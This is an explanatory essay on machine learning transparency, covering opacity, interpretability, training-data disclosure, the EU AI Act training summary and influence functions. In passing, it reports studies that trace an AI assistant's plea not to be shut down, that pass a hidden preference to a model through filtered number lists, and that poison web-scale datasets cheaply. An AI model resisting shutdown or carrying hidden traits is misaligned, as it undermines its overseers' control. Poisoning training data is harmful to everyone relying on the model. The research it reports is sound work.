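# Transparency of machine learning algorithms: the data used, the processing steps and the technical obstacles

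## What there is to see in a machine learning system

In machine learning, a computer derives the rule that turns an input into an output from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule. A bank that wants to catch fraudulent applications can collect old ones, label each as honest or fraudulent, and run a procedure that adjusts a formula until its outputs agree with the labels. The adjusted formula is called a model. Transparency means that people can find out what data went into a model and how the model gets from an input to a conclusion. Opacity is the lack of transparency, whatever the reason.

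Very different groups of people want transparency. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) writes that learned models now help to decide loans and insurance premiums and to detect tax evasion, and complains that banks and public bodies keep these models secret. Scientists have a similar problem with their own software. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, keep only about 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second, and some of them considered using neural networks to choose which to keep. Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that other physicists called this "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the software had discarded a particular event.

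Four separate things could be open to view in such cases:

- the training data, that is, the examples from which the computer derives the model;
- the learning procedure, the program that fits the model to those examples;
- the learned function, the rule from input to output that the finished model carries out;
- the single run, the one calculation on one machine that produced one conclusion.

The word "algorithm" covers both the learning procedure and the learned function, which causes much confusion. The learning procedure is ordinary software that people wrote and have often published, but nobody wrote the learned function, which the procedure produces from data.

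De Laat divides the process into phases (collecting data, constructing the model, and using it) and adds that a call for transparency must state what to disclose and to whom, whether an oversight body, the people affected, or everyone. According to de Laat, the phases are connected, so nobody can account for a model without accounting for its data. But a person can have all the data and still not know how the model works, as even a very small example shows.

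### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a bank runs a fraud check with two inputs. The input x1 is 1 if the customer's address has recently changed in the bank's own records and 0 if it has not, and x2 records the same for the address held by the card company. If neither record changed, nothing has happened. If both changed, the customer has probably moved house. If only one changed, the records may no longer agree, and the check should output 1 to flag a mismatch. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR, and teachers often use it as an example. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2017) introduces it straight after defining a neural network.

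A neural network consists of neurons, which are small units of calculation. Each neuron multiplies every one of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function that is not a straight line. (The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* carry the caption "This is not in your brain" beside a diagram of such a unit, and the resemblance to biology is indeed loose.) A common choice for the fixed function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone:

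ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Without the bend at zero, the fraud check would be a plain weighted sum, w1x1 + w2x2 + b, which can't give the right output in every case. b must be 0 for the output to be 0 when nothing changed, and both weights must then be 1 for the output to be 1 when a single record changed. But with those values, the output is 2 when both records changed, and it should be 0.

Network A repairs the sum with a correction:

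A(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

In Network A, two neurons form a layer, and a final neuron combines their outputs, which are called activations. Deeper networks have many layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Network A has nine parameters, including the final neuron's bias, which is zero, while large models have billions or more.

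Nobody has to pick these numbers by hand. Training usually starts from random values, runs the network on the examples and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, commonly as a squared difference called the loss. It then works out, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little, and moves the parameter a small step the other way. This is gradient descent. For a parameter w, a loss L and a step size η, the rule is

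w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Suppose training has already found every parameter of Network A except v, which should be −2 but is still −1. For a customer with two changed records, the network outputs 2 + v = 1 instead of 0, so the loss is (2 + v)² = 1 and its slope is 2(2 + v) = 2. With a step size of 0.25, v moves from −1 to −1.5 and the output falls to 0.5. The next step takes v to −1.75 and the output to 0.25. Each step halves the remaining error, and v approaches −2. Real training does this to all the parameters at once, over many batches of examples. It keeps whatever arithmetic lowers the error, without any instruction to count changes or compare addresses.

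### Same answers, different steps

Other arithmetic would have served as well. Network B computes

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

There are only four possible customers, so both networks can be worked out in full.

| x1 | x2 | A: ReLU(x1+x2) | A: ReLU(x1+x2−1) | Output of A | B: ReLU(x1−x2) | B: ReLU(x2−x1) | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
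| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two networks give the same output in every row but compute it in different steps. Network A counts the changed records and cancels the count when it reaches two. Network B has one neuron for a change in the bank's record alone and another for a change in the card company's record alone, and adds them. So the sentence "the check flagged this customer because only the card company's record had changed" describes a step in B but not in A, whose two neurons have the same activations whichever record changed. B's neurons have the same activations for a customer who moved house as for one who did not, while A's activations differ between the two.

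Someone with all the data still could not tell which network the bank is running, because the four rows are the only possible examples and both networks fit them with zero error.

The two networks always agree when the inputs are zeros and ones, but their different steps can give different answers on other inputs. For example, if the bank upgrades its software, the new version might send 0.5 for an address that has possibly changed. For a customer with 0.5 for both inputs, Network A gives ReLU(1) − 2 ReLU(0) = 1 and raises a flag, while Network B gives 0. An auditor who knew the steps could have foreseen this, but one who had only checked the four original cases and found no errors could not.

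Networks produced by training are even harder to interpret. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each on the same XOR function. They then tested every possible circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that can do the job with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that reproduced the function without error. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logical steps in about 536 different ways on average, giving 45,543 readings in all, most of them incompatible with one another. In other small networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but it remained far above one.

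These are toy networks, and nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a large model. But the team found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Whether this matters depends on what the account is for. An engineer who only wants to predict or adjust a network's behaviour can accept several accounts that all work, but it matters more to a customer who wants to know the actual reason for a decision.

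### Language models and the single run

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of several hundred words takes several hundred rounds. Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Even complete knowledge of the learned function is therefore not enough to determine what happened in a given run.

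Other things leave it open too. In August and September 2025 users of Claude, the language model of the company Anthropic, complained of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the blame on three faults in the machinery around the model:

- The company's routing software sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. In the worst hour this hit 16% of the requests to one version of the model.
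- A misconfiguration occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that had no business in the answer, and Thai or Chinese characters turned up in replies to English questions.
- A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, upset the shortcut that finds the most probable next tokens, and sometimes the likeliest token dropped out altogether.

The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Someone with access to every training document and parameter would not have found any of the three bugs.

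### Where opacity comes from

The failures to see described so far have different causes. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) sorts such causes into three kinds. A company or a state may keep the system secret, the viewer may lack the technical training to understand it, or the obstacle may lie in machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful. A bank that refuses to publish the nine parameters of its fraud check is keeping a secret. A customer who receives them but doesn't know what a weighted sum is lacks the training. If the bank replaces its small network with one that has several million parameters, its own engineers can read every number and still be unable to say why a customer was flagged. Burrell drew the distinction because the right remedy depends on the cause. Disclosure rules can end secrecy, and teaching or a hired expert can make up for missing skills,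 but neither removes the difficulty of understanding a network with millions of parameters.

The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity itself, and treats the opacity that comes from machine learning as a variant of an older idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), which is about simulations in science, gives two definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X when the nature of X makes it impossible for X ever to know all of those elements.

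Both definitions depend on who is trying to understand the system. The plain one also depends on when, so Network A may be opaque to a bank clerk on Monday and clear by Friday. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes from this that opacity comes in degrees and that study and good practice can lower it; essential opacity is the lowest level a given agent can reach.

Whether a language model is essentially opaque to human beings depends on which elements of its computation count as "relevant". Humphreys leaves the term loose, observing that a step one mathematician regards as part of the justification of a theorem may be too trivial for another to mention. If every multiplication is relevant, the model is essentially opaque, because there are too many multiplications to go through in a lifetime. If the relevant elements are a manageable number of larger steps, such as "count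 the changes, then cancel the count at two", it is no longer obvious that people cannot know them all, and someone has to examine the model to find out.

Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to current language models, stating that neither users nor engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to an output. Creel had already objected to framing the idea in terms of speed. Even a trivial sum on a modern computer goes by too fast to follow, yet anyone can understand it a moment later from the code and the logs. Slowing down a long program may not help either, because a person may not live long enough to check every step. Someone who did check them all might still not see how the steps jointly produce the result. Humphreys illustrates this with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer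 that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would print "a mountain of computer tape" with nothing on it marked as turbulence or temperature.

### What counts as seeing the steps

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three things people might mean by a transparent model.

People who call a model transparent may mean that a person can simulate it by taking the input and the parameters and working through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Both fraud checks meet this standard. Lipton points out that this depends on a model's size, not its type. A linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

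They may mean that a person can decompose it, so that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The parts of Network B are easy to interpret this way, but the −2 in Network A needs a sentence of explanation. Such meanings can change with the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

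Or they may mean that a person understands the training well enough to know whether it will settle on an answer and whether only one answer is possible. Mathematicians can prove both for linear models, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. A system can lack this kind of transparency even when it is transparent in another sense. In the fraud check, anyone can simulate the finished network, but the examples don't determine whether training ends at A, at B or somewhere else.

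Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the training, but the term is ambiguous because "algorithm" has two meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three headings but uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. A vendor who promises algorithmic transparency could therefore mean that the training can be understood or that the model's calculations can be examined.

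Creel finds simulation too weak a test on one reading, because a person might manage to follow a single easy path through a program (the one that ends at once in an error message, say) and learn next to nothing about the whole. Creel's own division asks what someone knows about a system:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. For Network A, that is the rule of counting changes and cancelling the count at two.
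- Structural transparency is knowing how the program or network brings that algorithm about: the neuron with a bias of −1 stays at zero until both records have changed, and its outgoing weight of −2 then wipes out the count.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware.

Any one of these can exist without the others. Creel's example for the run is a telescope hung from a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the memory and corrupt the measurements even though the algorithm is sound and the code is correct. Someone who has a deep network's weights and an image can trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense see how the calculation runs. They may still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, in which case they lack functional transparency on Creel's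 account.

This scheme has no separate category for training data. Creel discusses data under run transparency, using the example of the risk scores that some American courts consult to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These scores often rely on prior arrests. Where the police arrest members of one race more often for the same conduct, the scores are skewed too, and detecting this requires knowing how the data was collected, because inspecting the algorithm or the code won't reveal it. For a system that learns, it is natural to treat training as a run too, with the training data as its input. Run transparency then covers both the run that produced the model and the run that produced the conclusion, and a person may know a great deal about one and nothing about the other.

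### Six views

Researchers and advocates disagree about which of these things people should try to see, and how. Advocates of open training data say that disclosing the examples is the most feasible kind of transparency and exposes the most faults. Advocates of readable models would replace opaque networks in serious decisions with models a person can follow from start to finish, such as a short points score. Those who favour post-hoc explanation keep the opaque model and use a separate method afterwards to estimate which inputs mattered to its output. Researchers who take networks apart look for internal components that carry out identifiable steps, as the counting neuron does in Network A. Others would have language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and would look for the steps in that text. Still others think trust should rest on how a system performs in tests, whether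 or not anyone can see how it works.

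## The case for opening the training data

Training data is the part of a machine learning system that a developer can most easily disclose. The files already exist, so the developer only has to decide to release them, while researchers are still working out methods for interpreting a network's processing steps. Advocates of disclosure add that many faults enter a model through its training examples and cannot be identified by reading its parameters. For example, risk scores used in American courts are based on skewed arrest records.

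LAION-5B is a public list of nearly six billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (David Thiel, Stanford Internet Observatory, 2023) compared the list with records of known child abuse images and confirmed about a thousand matches. The organisation behind the list withdrew it and published a cleaned version the following year. Thiel could run the check because the list was public. Private collections scraped from the web may well contain the same material, but outsiders cannot check them.

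### Datasheets, model cards and fully open models

A developer can describe the data or hand it over. Researchers have proposed two standard documents for describing it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes one of them, modelled on electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet of its operating limits. Whoever assembles a dataset would answer a fixed set of questions: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others should not use it for, who distributes it and who maintains it. For the bank's fraud check, the sheet would record who decided that an old application was fraudulent, and whether the dataset leaves out applications that the bank rejected immediately, in which case the model was trained without examples of the clumsiest frauds.

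In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the model card, a page or two describing a finished model's intended uses, test data and results. The results are broken down by group so that readers can see a bad result for, say, older women even when the average is good. The proposal accepts a bare outline of the training data where the developer will not or cannot publish more, so a developer can fill in every heading and still tell readers almost nothing about the examples. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique from a European digital policy group, quotes Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, in which one category of data is whatever the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) cite a survey that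 found cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

Developers rarely release their training data. Many models they call open are only open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters but not the training data. A fully open model also includes the data (or scripts that rebuild it from public sources), the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. With the data, researchers can check whether it included a particular document or test question. With the code as well, and enough computers, they can repeat the training. Checkpoints let them see when a model picked up an ability, or restart training partway through with some of the data changed.

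Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, is a current example. The initiative released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. It published the parameters, the training code, the data-preparation scripts and the intermediate checkpoints. It also excluded pages that others had collected years before if the website's owner had since opted out, and outsiders can check this because the scripts are public. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does much the same with its Olmo models.

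### How much companies disclose

The best measure of ordinary practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run. (A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many products.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one point each. Of these, 30 concern the model itself, 36 its distribution and use, and 34 what goes into it, including 20 on data. On data, a company earns points for naming its five largest sources of each kind, saying where its data workers live and how it pays them, and describing the data well enough that an outsider could rebuild it.

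The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the researchers changed the test between the two editions. They rewrote the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several of them stricter so that vague statements no longer earned a point. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average is about 49, so roughly half of the fall comes from the change in the sample.

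Some of the fall reflects a real drop in disclosure. Wan and colleagues cite AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those approached agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 30% in 2025, when the researchers had to compile the reports for six of the 13 companies.

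Scores vary widely between companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies that release their models' parameters tend to score higher than those that do not, but releasing parameters does not guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release theirs and averaged 30. The type of customer also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on model inputs as the others, possibly because corporate buyers want answers about data before they sign a contract.

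Training data was one of the most opaque topics in all three editions. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This limits how far anyone can trust the published results, because a model trained on the test questions can score well through memorization. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December.

### The European summary of training content

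In the European Union disclosure is no longer voluntary. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The duty covers models released under free licences too. It is separate from any right a person may have to an explanation of a decision about them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in, and the amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

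| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| All data together | Size of each type within broad ranges; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences, and for which types (text, images and so on) |
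| Pages the provider scraped | Names of its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), the dates, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |

Small companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. No provider has to publish each source's share of the data or list individual works. An author can therefore learn that a provider scraped a publisher's website but not whether a particular book was in the data. The Commission only recommends that providers answer such questions on request.

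Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission adopted the group's categories of data but replaced the exact figures the group had requested with broad ranges. The objection has force, because a range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens spans a factor of ten thousand. The Commission answers that the Act calls for a summary "comprehensive" in scope but not "technically detailed", and that it had to protect trade secrets.

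The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. For the first year the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, could not impose penalties, and few companies complied. Blankvoort and colleagues, of Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, searched for summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. One was a document on Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the official form but lacked its title. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

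They then graded the five on 242 points, separately for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete and correct) and usefulness (whether someone can act on it). Apertus came first with 93% and 97%. Phi-4 came last with 33% and 25%; Microsoft had answered a question about the data used by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, which can differ from how much the public learns. Bria AI, which trains its image model only on licensed pictures, scored 87% and 95% partly because the form requires so little about licensed data. The graders also treated optional fields as compulsory, so a low mark does not prove a breach of the law.

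Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. As Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) points out, an amending law had postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but left this date alone. The AI Office can now demand documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Within days the Dublin group counted 39 summaries, though it thought 20 more were missing. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the typical faults:

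- No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires the list.
- Most providers wrote that they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages they took.
- Some wording was empty. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a certain measure to filter out illegal content.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and the Commission contacted developers that had published no summary.

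By early December the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but lacked it. The threat of fines evidently led companies to publish summaries but did much less to improve their quality. The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ for transparency, and those for Anthropic's recent Claude models mostly got a C. For usefulness, these summaries got a C or D+. The top grades went to small developers such as Pleias, a French company. The list of missing summaries includes several of IBM's Granite models and Writer's Palmyra X5, although IBM and Writer took the first two places in the Transparency Index. A company can evidently be open by one standard and fail another, though some of the tracker's verdicts are preliminary.

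### Objections to disclosure, and replies

De Laat examined the main objections to full transparency. Publishing the data may expose the people in it, publishing the model may help people game it, and a company that publishes either may lose its lead over competitors.

People can still be identified in published data after their names are removed. In 2006 Netflix released the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers without their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) calculated that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could identify that subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong. A bank that published its loan applications would run the same risk with more sensitive information. One reply to this objection is that developers can publish a datasheet or a summary,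 which exposes nobody. Another is that keeping the data secret protects people less than it seems to, because models memorise some of what they train on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word from its unpublished training data, some with names and telephone numbers.

A fraudster who knew the fraud check's rule would game it by changing both address records instead of one. Publishing the check's four training examples would reveal that rule completely. The rule would be much harder to infer from millions of varied examples, and a list of sources would reveal even less.

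Web data can also be gamed, because anyone who knows which pages developers will download can try to change them first. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that public image lists contained links to expired internet domains, and that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of a large dataset. Publishers can guard against this by adding a digital fingerprint of each file to the list, so that users can detect any later change and discard the file.

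Trade secrets are the hardest objection to judge from outside, because only the company knows what its secret is worth. The choice and mixture of data do affect a model's quality, and a competitor could copy them. But companies also have a reason to withhold a list of sources because it can serve as evidence in court. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Rightsholders would say they need the list for that evidence, and the AI Act names them among those the summary of training data should help.

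De Laat concludes that, for the time being, full access should normally be limited to oversight bodies. That meets all three objections, provided the overseer has the staff and the will to look. But the European AI Office has said that it will not check a model's training data work by work, and an outside researcher found the abuse images in LAION-5B. Combining confidential access for a regulator with a decent public summary looks more promising than either alone.

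### Which examples mattered

If a developer published all its training data, readers would have several trillion tokens to search. Finding a document among them shows that the model could have learned from it, but not that the document affected the model's output. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate which examples most affected a given output.

The direct way is to delete one example, train again and compare the two models. With a large language model one retraining can cost millions, and there are billions of examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted a shortcut that statisticians had developed in the 1970s. It estimates the effect of removing an example from the finished model alone:

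I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is a training example and t a test example, the case whose outcome needs explaining. The other terms are these:

- θ̂ is the list of parameters at the end of training, where the average loss over all n training examples is at its lowest.
- L(z, θ̂) is the loss on z with those parameters.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the training gradient, the list of that loss's slopes, one for each parameter, as in gradient descent.
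- ∇L(t, θ̂) is the test gradient, the same list of slopes for the test example. The raised T means that each of its entries multiplies the matching entry of what follows, and the products are then added up.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of how fast the slopes of the average training loss themselves change as the parameters move. It measures curvature, and H⁻¹ is its inverse, the matrix counterpart of dividing by H.

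The formula comes from giving z a small extra weight ε in training and working out how the loss on t changes. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z, θ̂), so the old parameters no longer minimize the training loss and must move until the total slope is zero again. Since H gives the change in slope per unit of movement, the move is approximately −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying this by the test gradient gives the change in the loss on t, and dividing by ε gives I(z, t). If I(z, t) is positive, more weight on z increases the loss on t. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, and the loss on t should change by about −I(z, t)/n.

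A very simple model might have one parameter, θ, and predict that number for everyone. If the training examples are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on an example z is (z − θ)²/2, training sets θ to the mean, 4. The slope of the loss on an example is θ − z, so the training gradient of 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The slope changes by 1 when θ changes by 1, so H = 1. Removing 9 means ε = −1/3, so the estimated change in θ is −(−1/3) × 1 × (−5) = −5/3, which takes the prediction from 4 to about 2.33. Retraining without 9 would give 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

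The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all three examples. With 9 removed, the other two have a curvature of only 2/3. Dividing −5/3 by 2/3 gives −2.5, and 4 − 2.5 is 1.5, the exact answer. With a million examples, removing one hardly changes the curvature, so this error almost vanishes.

The test example has a true value of 2 and the model predicts 4, so the test loss and the test gradient are both 2. The table compares the estimates with real retraining.

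| Example removed | Prediction after retraining | Estimated prediction | True change in test loss | Estimated change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | +4.125 | +2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.67 | +2.5 | +1.33 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.33 | −1.875 | −3.33 |

The estimates have the right signs and rank the three examples correctly, but their sizes are inaccurate. The last one is impossible, since the loss started at 2 and can't fall below zero. The formula assumes the loss changes in a straight line, but the real loss curves. It is better for ranking examples than for predicting the effect of removing one.

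### Attribution in language models

A language model's Hessian is too large to compute in full. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have more than 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it by splitting it into blocks, one or more for each layer, and applied the method at Anthropic to models of up to that size. They traced, among other outputs, an AI assistant's plea not to be shut down. The most influential training passages for a model of 810 million parameters only shared phrases with the plea, while those for the largest model were related in theme and included a story about a machine's survival. They also found that influence fell to nearly nothing when a passage had the key phrases in the opposite order.

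Such findings are suggestive, but nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to confirm them. The formula also assumes that training stopped at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but the loss of a deep network has a more complicated shape. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on tasks with a known answer, such as finding the harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset. Influence functions did poorly in most settings. The researchers attribute this partly to the approximations and unfinished training. They also fault the definition itself, because a change in the parameters need not bring a matching change in behaviour.

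Later results are mixed. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at every task, and simple baselines sometimes did as well. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) had more success by working backwards through the actual training run instead of relying on the shape of the loss at its end. Its estimates came close to what retraining produced, including for language models given further training on a small dataset. But the method needs control of the whole run, which almost no one except the developer has. It also has to repeat much of the work for each output being explained.

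### A text match is not a cause

Searching the training data for the words of the output takes less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the Olmo models (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It uses an index, built in advance, that sorts every position in several trillion tokens of training text, much as a concordance sorts the words of a book. When the model answers, the tool finds the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps those made up of the rarest words, fetches some documents containing each passage, and ranks the documents by how closely their subject fits the conversation. This takes a few seconds. A user can see, for example, that a date in an answer also appears on a particular web page, and judge whether the page is reliable.

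Such a search is possible only with a fully open model, which is a good argument for opening the training data. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the answer. If a phrase appears on ten thousand pages, deleting the one displayed would change nothing. A model can also take a fact from a page in another language that shares no words with its answer. In the example of the mean, the training value 2 matches the test value exactly, but removing 1 makes the prediction worse than removing 2 does.

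Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared the training passages that state a fact with those that influence a model to produce it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. In a model of 8 billion parameters, keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding influential ones. One more training step on the passages found by the gradient-based method raised the probability of the correct answer more than a step on those found by keyword search. The two kinds of passage became more alike as models grew and trained on more text. Readers should therefore search for matching text to verify an answer, but finding out why the model gave it requires an estimate of influence, which is prone to error.

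### What open data leaves unseen

Sometimes a human reader cannot see the relevant property of the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to be fond of owls and had it write out lists of numbers. They removed anything suspicious and trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points. An inspector could have read every line of the dataset without finding the cause, because it lay in how the data fitted one particular network. Developers now train many models on the output of others, so this could happen in practice. On the European form, developers must at least name the model that produced the data, which would have been the only clue in this experiment.

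Other things that affect a chatbot's answers never enter the training data. A chatbot may look up web pages while it composes an answer, and the Commission does not require the summary to cover those pages. The server faults that spoiled some of Claude's answers in 2025 were also unrelated to training examples.

The steps of the calculation also remain hidden. The same data can yield different models, as it did with the two fraud checks, and attribution links an example to an output without describing what happens in between. A bank with perfect influence scores for its check could tell a customer which past applications pushed the check towards raising the flag, but not whether the check counted the changed records or processed each one separately.

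## The case for models simple enough to read, and what they cost in accuracy

A bank that wants to tell customers how its fraud check works can start with a model whose steps they can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. She objects to the usual alternative of training an opaque model (a "black box") and then explaining its outputs with a separate method such as LIME or SHAP.

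Rudin's main argument is that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the black box on every input, the bank could use the explanation as its model instead. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it misdescribes the black box on the other 10%, and customers cannot tell which group they are in.

Matching a model's outputs is also not enough to explain it, as Networks A and B showed. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts consult. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula that includes race can approximate a score that does not. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

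The argument is weaker against explanations that are only meant to be partial. For example, "Your two address records disagree" is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. The argument is strongest when a court or a bank presents the explanation as the actual reason for a decision.

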